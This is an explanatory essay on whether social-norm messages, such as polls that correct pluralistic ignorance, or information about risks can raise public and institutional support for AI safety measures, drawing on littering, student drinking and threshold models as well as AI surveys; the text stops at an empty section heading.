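# Changing social norms to increase support for measures that reduce AI risk

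## Social norms and the measures meant to reduce AI risk

A social norm is a shared standard of what people in a group do or approve of. Since the late 1980s, campaigners on student drinking, energy use and other subjects have tried to change behaviour by telling people about the norms of their own group. The same technique might raise support for AI risk-reduction measures, which are laws, company practices and user behaviour meant to lower the chance or severity of harm. It might also have no effect, or backfire. Researchers have run few experiments on norms about AI, so much of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as littering.

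Suppose a voter thinks the government should make companies test powerful AI models for safety before release. She believes most people don't share this view, so she never brings it up at work or writes to her representative. If the polls are right, she is wrong about what most people think. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of US adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

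A group's descriptive norm is what most of its members do. Among this voter's colleagues, the norm is to say nothing about AI policy. The injunctive norm is what most members approve or disapprove of, and according to the poll, the injunctive norm among American adults favors review. She can't observe either norm across a whole country, so she relies on a perceived norm, her belief about what others do or approve of, which can be wrong. Her belief about what others approve of is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. If most of her colleagues privately agree with her and make the same mistake about each other's views, the office is in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which a group's members share a mistaken belief about the group's views. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an example of such a misjudgement in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Interviewers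 in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

A dynamic norm is information that a behaviour or opinion is becoming more common, whatever its present level, so it appeals to people whose cause is still in the minority. In *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, Sparkman and Walton (2017) tested the idea on meat eating, which was common in the United States but declining. Telling people about the decline increased their interest in eating less meat in three experiments and doubled orders of meatless meals at a café in a fourth.

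All of these can go into a norm message, which is a statement of what others do or approve of, meant to change attitudes or behaviour. A consensus message is a norm message that reports agreement among the public or among experts. Telling the voter about the 89% would be a public consensus message, while telling her how many AI researchers want the same thing would be an expert consensus message. The two may not work alike.

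### Attention to the norm

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that a norm guides behaviour mainly when a person's attention is on it. They were replying to some psychologists who had concluded that the concept explained very little, given how often people break norms. They added that researchers had to distinguish descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of), since the two can encourage opposite behaviour.

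Their first test took place in a hospital parking garage. The researchers covered the floor with litter on some occasions and cleaned it on others, and put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car. As visitors walked to their cars, an accomplice either dropped a handbill in front of them or walked past without littering. On the littered floor, 32% of drivers threw their own handbill on the ground when the accomplice walked past, and 54% did so when the accomplice littered. On the clean floor, the rate fell from 14% to 6% when the accomplice littered. If drivers had simply been imitating the accomplice, the rate would have risen on both floors. Cialdini and colleagues argued that the falling handbill drew people's attention to the floor, where they could see what most people did there.

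Neither of those differences was statistically significant by itself, though the contrast between them was. So the researchers ran a larger study of 484 residents at the mailboxes of a women's dormitory. A single piece of watermelon rind on an otherwise clean floor cut littering from 10.7% to 3.6%, while a floor full of rubbish raised it to 26.7%. The watermelon result may not hold up, however. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, also found that the state of the floor influenced littering, but that even one piece of litter can lead people to drop more.

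The evidence on injunctive norms began by accident, when wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody added to it. The researchers then swept litter into piles on purpose. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor, 18% of people littered near the piles and 45% littered where the litter was scattered. When nobody drew attention to it, the figures were almost the same, at 29% and 33%. In a last study, at a public library, drivers dropped 10% of the handbills that asked them not to litter and 25% of those that suggested visiting an art museum.

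Cialdini and colleagues concluded that pointing people to a descriptive norm helps only where most people already behave well. Elsewhere, it draws attention to how common the bad behavior is. Injunctive norms work in more settings. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, found that a focus on disapproval reduced littering whether the surroundings were clean or dirty. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, reported three experiments with 552 adults, who obeyed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to norms.

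If the theory carries over to AI, a campaign that complains that hardly anyone checks a chatbot's answers may be advertising the wrong norm, and it would do better to mention how many people think one should check. This is an extrapolation, and the 1990 paper acknowledges that its studies did not measure what people were attending to, so the mechanism is partly a guess. The drivers at the library who littered almost always did so within five seconds of reading the handbill, whereas a voter has to remember a message about AI regulation for weeks or months before she can act on it.

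### Expectations about other people

Focus theory leaves open why a person who notices a norm should care about it. Bicchieri's answer is that people follow a social norm if they expect others to follow it and think that others expect it of them. Her book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, sets this out formally. Take a rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

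1. Each of these people knows that *R* exists and applies in *S*.
2. Each prefers to follow *R* in *S*, provided that (a) she believes enough others follow it and (b) she believes enough others expect her to follow it. For some people (b) has to be stronger, and they comply only if they think the others also want them to and may reward or punish them.

Bicchieri calls (a) an empirical expectation and (b) a normative expectation. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an empirical expectation as a first-order belief that people will behave in a certain way, and a normative expectation as a second-order belief that they ought to.

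It follows that a norm can exist while nobody obeys it. For example, every engineer at a company might be willing to report a failed safety test if she thought her colleagues would do so and would expect the same of her. If none of them thinks this, none will report. Norm messages are appealing in theory because changing these expectations would lead the engineers to report, even if their values stayed the same. But a message can fall short. The voter learns from the 89% figure what other people approve of, but not whether any of them has ever written to a representative. On Bicchieri's account, she may need to believe both that others approve and that they act. People also differ in how many others they count as "enough".

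Bicchieri uses "social norm" more narrowly than Cialdini and colleagues do. She excludes fashions and traffic conventions, where people already benefit from doing what others do, and reserves the term for rules that often go against narrow self-interest, such as rules of fairness and reciprocity. Once people stop expecting others to follow such a rule, they go back to pursuing their own interests. A developer that holds back a product for more testing is arguably in this position, since it accepts a disadvantage that its competitors may not. Bicchieri offers her definition as a rational reconstruction and doesn't claim that people consciously check its conditions. She thinks much compliance is automatic and depends on which norm the situation brings to mind, which is close to what Cialdini and colleagues found in the garage.

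Bicchieri also distinguishes norms from habits, private attitudes and laws. A habit doesn't depend on other people. She brushes her teeth, for example, whether or not she expects anyone else to. A private attitude doesn't depend on other people either, and it can differ sharply from common practice. She describes a society where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though many individuals condemn it and the law forbids it. Knowing someone's opinion of bribes there tells you little about whether he will pay one. Laws are backed by formal sanctions, whereas people who break a norm face gossip, open censure or exclusion, and sometimes no penalty.

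The difference between law and norm matters a good deal for AI at present. In September 2026, six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal and external safety audits. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. If companies keep to it, it will presumably be because of what they expect of one another and of the public. That same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking instead for a law with binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

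### Who needs to do what

"Support for AI safety" can mean quite different acts, depending on who is supporting it:

- Members of the public back or oppose laws and pauses, in surveys, in letters and at the ballot box. In the 2026 midterm elections voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
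- Users check a system's outputs, disclose that they used AI, or leave a product they consider unsafe. Checking has to be selective to be of any use. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) therefore measures whether people follow correct advice and also resist incorrect advice.
- Staff at AI companies document their work, report problems and refuse tasks. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would protect whistleblowers and oblige developers to report major safety incidents, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.
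- Policymakers sponsor bills and vote on them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one example, the American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, for a review of 30 days that the agency could extend by another 30.

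The behaviour scientist Alexander Saeri recommends asking "who needs to do what differently" before choosing any intervention. In his experience, most organisations that want people to comply use their usual method, whether education, incentives or punishment, without investigating what influences the behaviour. When the intervention fails, some of them tell him that the reason was obvious.

Saeri uses the example of audit trails, which Avin and colleagues recommended to AI developers in 2021. An audit trail is a record of how a team built a system, including details such as where the training data came from and who might be at risk from the product, that an outside auditor can inspect. Saeri's "who" is the machine-learning teams in mid-size AI firms, and his "what" is documenting their development process. For the diagnosis, he asks whether the teams know how to document their work, have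 the time, and think it worthwhile, and whether documenting is normal among their peers. He imagines interviews in which firms worry that the records would expose customers' data and break privacy rules.

A message that most firms keep audit trails would not address that worry. Such a message might help if the interviews had shown that engineers think only timid companies document their work. Showing people what is common and acceptable is one of nine kinds of intervention Saeri lists, which also include training, incentives and removing obstacles. He invented the findings to illustrate a method, so they are not evidence about real firms. He chose mid-size firms because behaviour science works best where there are at least tens or hundreds of actors to influence. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they may need a different approach.

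### Four outcomes

Even when a norm message targets a well-chosen behaviour, it can succeed on one outcome but not another. Studies often don't distinguish between four outcomes: the perceived norm (what a person thinks others do or approve of), private attitude (what she thinks herself), stated policy support (what she says in a survey) and observed action (what she does).

News of a poll showing majority support for safety tests could greatly change what a voter who quietly favours them believes about other people's views. Her private attitude and stated support can hardly change, because she is already in favour and would say so to a pollster. Any gain has to come from what she says or does publicly. The same news might raise the stated support of someone who opposes testing, perhaps only because he would rather give the popular answer, without changing his private attitude. A survey that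 finds no average effect on support could therefore miss a change in how openly people like her show their support, and a positive effect could come from people like him who haven't changed their minds.

Some researchers have measured private attitudes, perceived norms and later behaviour separately. In a study of student drinking, Prentice and Miller asked students how comfortable they were with alcohol on campus and how comfortable they thought their friends and the average student were. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) uses Prentice and Miller's materials because they separate these three outcomes.

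The evidence on AI is thinner and comes mostly from surveys. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers and found that people who took an interest in AI and searched for information were more aware of EU regulation, but this did not translate directly into support for it. Support depended more on whether respondents judged the policy adequate. Salience, meaning how important people rank an issue against other issues, is different from both awareness and support. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that figure doesn't show which safety measures they wanted. Voting on the ballot measures is real action, but a person can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill. The litter experiments carefully counted what people did, but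 didn't ask them what they believed.

There are three competing views about how to increase support for risk-reduction measures. The first is that many people already favour the measures but don't say so because they wrongly believe that others don't favour them, and that correcting this belief would lead them to express their support. The second is that a lack of information about AI, its risks or the measures limits support, so campaigners should explain these before reporting anyone's opinion of them. The third is that norm campaigns are weak or harmful, because their effects are small or short-lived and they can provoke reactance (resistance caused by feeling that one's freedom to choose is under pressure) or a boomerang effect (a change in the opposite direction to the one intended).

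## The case for correcting false beliefs about what others think

If many people already support measures to reduce AI risk but underestimate how many others do, campaigners have an unusually easy job. They can truthfully tell people how much support exists, without having to change anyone's values or explain how AI works. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from research on race relations, student drinking and climate change. For AI itself, there is only an argument and a few anecdotes.

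### From Allport to the Princeton studies

The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the error in 1924, calling it the "illusion of universality of opinions". According to Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Allport thought it arose because people need to know what their peers usually feel and do but have to work this out from limited information. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Katz had surveyed white fraternity members, most of whom said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers showed that they did this because those who favoured admission wrongly believed they were in the minority.

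Later researchers found the same mistake among white Americans who had stopped supporting segregation but went along with it because they thought other white people still supported it. Miller sees a general pattern in which people's beliefs about what their society thinks lag behind changes in private opinion. In a 1972 study at Vassar College, students made the opposite error, thinking their peers were more liberal than they really were, apparently because the most liberal people on campus were also the most outspoken.

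In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of drinking at Princeton. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student, so as a group they overestimated how comfortable their peers were. In the second study, they also rated themselves as less comfortable than their own friends. The third study followed students over a semester and found that men's private attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly imagined, while women's did not. In the fourth, students who mistakenly believed they were out of step with their peers felt more alienated from campus life. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, include the paper among 12 classic studies whose effects they consider well established by independent replication.

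The result for the men is a reason to correct such a misperception. If it carries over to AI, people who favour safety testing but wrongly think others oppose it may gradually stop favouring it.

Prentice then tested whether telling students about the error would change anything. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, pointed out that ordinary alcohol education tries to teach moderate attitudes that most students already have. In one earlier survey, almost two thirds of students chose the statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose a more permissive one. But over 60% thought the general campus attitude was more permissive.

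Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned new Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion, and 452 students attended. One kind covered the evidence that students misjudge how comfortable their peers are with drinking, and the other covered how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first kind reported drinking significantly less than students from the second. The results pointed to students feeling less bound by the drinking norm once they knew that not everyone supported it, rather than concluding that their peers approved of less drinking than they had thought.

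This is encouraging for the first view, but the students reported their own drinking, only some of them answered the follow-up, and the study had no comparison group without a discussion. A student can also drink less without telling anyone, while someone who supports an AI law in front of sceptical colleagues is more exposed.

### How silence spreads

A voter privately favours safety testing but keeps quiet because she expects an argument. Her colleagues take her silence to mean that she opposes testing or doesn't care. This gives those who also favour it another reason to keep quiet, and their silence reinforces her expectation of an argument. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence in 1974.

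Oddly, people misread others' silence even though each knows from her own case that a silent person may agree. Miller gives the example of a lecture that nobody understands. Each student keeps her hand down for fear of asking a stupid question, then sees the other lowered hands and concludes that everyone else understood.

Miller argues that pluralistic ignorance can occur alongside the false consensus effect, though the two may seem to be opposite mistakes. Psychologists have found this second effect in people who assume that others are more like themselves than they are. Suppose 80% of an office supports safety testing, supporters guess that 50% do, and opponents guess 30%. Each side's guess leans towards its own opinion, which is false consensus, but both guesses are far too low, which is pluralistic ignorance.

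People sometimes go beyond staying silent and express a view they don't hold. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it in 1989 to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. An engineer who privately values safety reviews might complain about them at lunch because she thinks everyone else does. Her complaint misleads her colleagues more than silence would, because it gives them false evidence of opposition.

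### Thresholds

Why would a small piece of information release so much support? Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to change her mind. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. It is the point at which the benefits of acting start to exceed the costs for her. If *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have acted by time *t*, then

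*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

The process stops when the share no longer changes. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with riot thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person riots. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold. Granovetter thought such models would be especially useful where most people clearly favour an action but nobody takes it.

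The same arithmetic applies to ten colleagues who would each call for outside safety audits if they expected enough of the others to do so. In the table, a "round" is one chance for everyone to react to what has happened so far.

| Thresholds of the ten colleagues | Speakers they expect at the start | Speakers in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 |
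| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1, then no change |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, after a private survey | 7 | 8, 9, 10 |

Changing one threshold from 1 to 2 silences nine people. A private survey then leads everyone to expect seven speakers. The eight people with thresholds of 7 or less speak at once, which prompts the person with threshold 8 to speak, and then the person with threshold 9. The survey changes nobody's opinion or threshold. In this office, an expectation of two speakers would also have been enough to get all ten people to speak.

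The example assumes that people read private agreement as willingness to speak. A survey can show that seven colleagues want audits without showing that all seven would say so. If each person assumes that most of the seven are as timid as she is, she will still expect only one to speak, and the silence will continue. Bicchieri's distinction between what people approve of and what they do raises the same problem. A survey might avoid it by asking people whether they would speak up if enough others did. A group of employees could also use an open letter, where each signature is a visible act.

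If only seven of the ten really want audits but all ten end up calling for them, the other three are falsifying their preferences in favour of safety. That would make support look firmer than it is, and those three might stop backing audits when the audits start to take up their time.

### A model in which opinions change

Granovetter and Kuran both held private preferences fixed. That makes their models an awkward fit for AI, where opinions may be changing quickly. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model, published in the journal PNAS, in which private attitudes and beliefs about others both change over time. Each person chooses between an old norm and a new one, and has three variables:

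- Her action *x* is 1 if she publicly supports the new norm, −1 if she supports the old one and 0 if she stays silent.
- Her attitude *y* is her private preference, from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new one).
- Her second-order belief *ỹ* is her guess at the average attitude of everyone else, on the same scale.

She chooses the action with the highest utility *u*:

*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*

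Here *b* is the benefit of supporting the new norm, and *c* is what she loses by taking any public position. The weight *k*₁ measures how much she cares about acting on her own view, and *k*₂ how much she cares about what others think. Silence always gives a utility of 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman moderately favours the new norm (*y* = 0.5) but thinks most people are against it (*ỹ* = −0.6). Let *b* and *c* both be 0.2, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ both 0.5. Supporting the new norm gives her −0.05 and supporting the old one gives her −0.35, so she stays silent. Now suppose she cares less about her own view (*k*₁ = 0.2) and more about other people's (*k*₂ = 1). Supporting the old norm then gives her 0.1, so she endorses a norm she privately dislikes. With the original weights, if a poll convinces her that opinion is evenly split (*ỹ* = 0), supporting the new norm gives her 0.25 and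 she speaks up. But if the penalty for speaking were 0.6 instead of 0.2, she would stay silent even after seeing the poll.

After each round, people's attitudes move towards what they have just done and what they see others doing. Their beliefs about what others think move towards their own attitudes and what they see others doing. A larger benefit pushes both attitudes and beliefs towards the new norm. People see the average position of those who took one, so silent supporters aren't included.

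Gavrilets and colleagues compare "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviation, with more permissive "loose" ones. They assume that people in tight cultures give more weight to what others think, give less weight to their own views, and update their attitudes and beliefs more slowly.

Their main result is that pluralistic ignorance can arise even if nobody is silent or dishonest. Others cannot tell that a person has changed her mind until she changes her behaviour, and the first few people to do so barely affect the average. Beliefs about others' attitudes therefore lag behind their actual attitudes. In loose cultures, attitudes change fast, so the gap grows large and then closes quickly. In tight cultures, the gap is smaller but lasts longer. It eventually closes in both if everyone can observe everyone else, but people who mostly observe their own neighbours can go on misjudging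 opinion.

If opinion on AI follows this path, a single survey could find a large misperception or almost none, depending on when it was done. In that case, a campaign to correct beliefs may only bring forward a change that would have happened anyway. That could still be very valuable if the aim is to have safety rules in place before more capable systems arrive.

Based on the model, Gavrilets and colleagues recommend that efforts in loose cultures explain the benefits of the new norm and publish accurate polls or pledges from peers, because beliefs about what others think won't keep up with actual opinion by themselves. In tight cultures, they recommend making it safer to speak, for example through anonymity or legal protection. An AI company with strict confidentiality and a strong internal culture might resemble a tight culture even in a fairly loose country, in which case whistleblower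 protection could do more there than a poll. This is a guess, as the paper does not discuss AI.

The paper has no data of its own. It links tightness to the other parameters through simple assumed equations, which it acknowledges still need to be calibrated against real cultures. The model allows only two options, so it can't represent someone who wants audits but opposes a pause. It also leaves out news coverage and unrepresentative social circles, although Miller considers the visibility of extreme minorities a major source of the problem. A campaigner can't use the model to work out how long to wait, because the paper estimates that 500 steps might correspond to 50 to 100 days for a habit like recycling and 10 to 40 years for opinions on abortion.

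### The argument about AI

Nate Soares applies similar reasoning to AI in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares thinks many people in AI policy share this fear but discuss milder risks because they expect listeners to find talk of extinction absurd. He argues that this expectation is often wrong and partly self-fulfilling. Listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of her view encourages them to treat it as shameful.

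He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and said that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, in a process that could begin within three years.

Soares's other evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time of writing none of them had agreed to do so publicly.

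This looks a lot like hidden support, but the evidence is weak. Soares says it is filtered in some ways, because most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to cold emails. Private praise also differs from an anonymous survey answer, since a politician who compliments an author may just be polite. Some people have told Soares that officials are simply saying what they think their supporters want to hear, in which case the private statement would be the false one.

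Soares also disagrees with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who helped draft the bill, thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought the bill should have openly named the threat of extinction, because politicians who heard only about reporting requirements took it for ordinary regulation of a normal industry. He concedes that the veto was consistent with both views.

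The replies to Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on the forum LessWrong contain better objections. A commenter called Buck argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. He also thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. If he is right, politicians changed their minds about the risk itself, and learning what others thought had little to do with it. Soares answered that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and that people who had spoken bluntly to politicians deserved some of the credit. Neither had data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

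Other replies were closer to Granovetter's account. One commenter imagined a politician who accepts the argument about AI but sees no colleagues taking an interest and doesn't want to be the first. Another, who had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, said that hiding the main concern hadn't helped recruitment. The group had tried to reach people through other complaints about AI, and got its material into a Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to generative AI in art, but nobody responded. This is one person's experience, but it counts against the idea that a milder message always attracts more people.

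A newcomer to the forum doubted that isolation was the problem. In his experience, ordinary people lose interest because they feel they can't influence what happens. Telling them that most others agree might help if it makes success seem more likely, but it might make things worse if they conclude that even a majority can't get its way.

Soares's remedy, courage, lowers the number of other speakers people require before they speak, whereas a poll raises the number they expect. In the office of ten, if one of the two people with a threshold of 2 decided that one other speaker was enough, the chain would be complete again and all ten would speak without a survey.

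### When a correction could work

A poll or similar message can bring out hidden support only if people underestimate how much support exists. Correcting a group like the Vassar students, who overestimated how many peers shared the prevailing view, would tell supporters that they have fewer allies than they thought. People must also underestimate support for the specific measure. They often do so on other issues such as climate policy, but that doesn't establish that they do so for AI audits or a pause. Even people who share Soares's worry can agree on less than it seems. One commenter who put the chance of disaster nearer 25% than 90% wrote that he couldn't honestly say the race to build superintelligence "should stop" without knowing how, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse.

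People also have to believe the correction. A voter who distrusts pollsters, or who notices that an advocacy group paid for the survey, may keep her old belief. And it helps if others hear the correction at the same time. The students in Schroeder and Prentice's study heard the evidence together and discussed it with people they lived alongside. A voter who reads a poll alone learns that many people share her view, but she doesn't know whether her colleagues have seen the poll, so she may still expect them to keep quiet.

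Finally, she has to care what that group thinks. In the equation of Gavrilets and colleagues, someone whose *k*₂ is zero acts the same whatever she believes about others. Most people presumably care what some groups think and not others. A senator may pay attention to voters in her state and ignore a survey of AI researchers. An engineer may care what her own team thinks but hardly care about the national public. The 89% figure is for American adults, not the ten coworkers whose opinions concern the voter.

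## The case for informing people about the risks

A poll can reveal only support that already exists. Many people may have no opinion on safety testing because nobody has told them why an AI model might need it. On the information view, campaigners should explain why testing might be needed before they report what other people think.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". ControlAI now pays YouTube creators to help close that gap with videos such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid video drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 combined in 2025 and 2026. View counts don't measure what viewers learned, however.

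Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting answers. It estimated that 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. This gap may have narrowed since. In a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). But the two polls' questions were too different for the results to show a trend.

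Most of the evidence on this view comes from studies of AI, which is an advantage over the research on student drinking and segregation. But the studies are often small and usually measure worry about AI instead of support for a law.

### The knowledge-deficit model

Researchers who study science communication call the simplest form of this view the knowledge-deficit model. It assumes that people ignore or reject scientists' advice because they lack information, so informing them should lead them to accept it. For example, a voter might learn that companies can't reliably predict what a new AI model will do, decide that an accident is more likely than she had thought, conclude that the government should require tests, and write to her representative.

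The standard objection is that giving people facts often doesn't increase their support for a policy. People judge new facts by whether they trust the source and whether the facts fit their values and party loyalties. Even someone who accepts everything a climate scientist says about warming may oppose a carbon tax because she thinks the government would waste the money, and telling her more about warming wouldn't change that. The objection is based mainly on climate change and other scientific controversies in which political parties have already taken sides. Facts may influence people more on AI, where party positions are less settled.

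However, support for regulation doesn't seem to require much technical knowledge. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that only 24% of respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy knew how language models work, yet 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The knowledge question offered three answers, so people choosing at random would have done better. Voters can want drugs tested without knowing any chemistry, and they may think about AI in the same way.

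Awareness of AI has also risen much faster than concern. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of US adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports a different survey in which concern grew only from 30% to 33% in a year. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, since much of what people heard may have been about new products rather than risks.

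A more plausible version of the information view is that people lack a reason to care. Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites an earlier survey in which 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. So more than half of those who considered extinction a real possibility didn't worry about it much. Since they already believe AI could cause extinction, another article explaining how would presumably do little to make them care.

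### Who changes their mind

Wilson ran a pilot experiment with 100 people, who spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. That is a lot for three minutes, but people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and they can say they are more worried without having to act on it.

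*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using the same survey questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the MIRI president who urges people to speak bluntly about extinction, talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Both surveys included a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

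The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so the median could only move by a whole range. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 61% gave the same answer both times, 33% went up and 7% went down.

The changes were concentrated among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This pattern fits the information view, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

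It's hard to say how far the result extends to people who wouldn't go to such a talk. The roughly 180 attendees had chosen to spend an evening on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. The study had no comparison group or later survey, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even though the survey was anonymous. Attendees also heard each other's questions and could see whether others took the argument seriously, so the event may have conveyed a norm as well as information.

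People who work in AI might be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 respondents were asked how well they knew ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

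Those who knew less were less worried. For example, 41% of people less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), but only 15% of those familiar with it, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

But people who worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship programme, and they were bound to be both knowledgeable and concerned. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

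Field's survey included an experiment that could have settled the direction of cause and effect. Each participant read one randomly chosen text:

- a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook
- an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology in general
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, as a baseline

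Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Still, if a few pages by a respected colleague could readily turn sceptics into supporters, the experiment would probably have shown some sign of it. A short reading may be an unfair test of the information view, since it would have to make up for years of not following the subject.

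### Do warnings about extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings have worried that they draw attention away from the discrimination and disinformation that AI already causes. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three experiments in which political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

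The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms, whatever they had read. The study is large, and the researchers published their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to pick out favorable results. It is good evidence that campaigners can talk about extinction without weakening concern about bias or job losses. It doesn't show whether they should, because people can become more concerned about a catastrophe without acting on that concern, for example by writing to a senator.

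### The dispute over extinction messages

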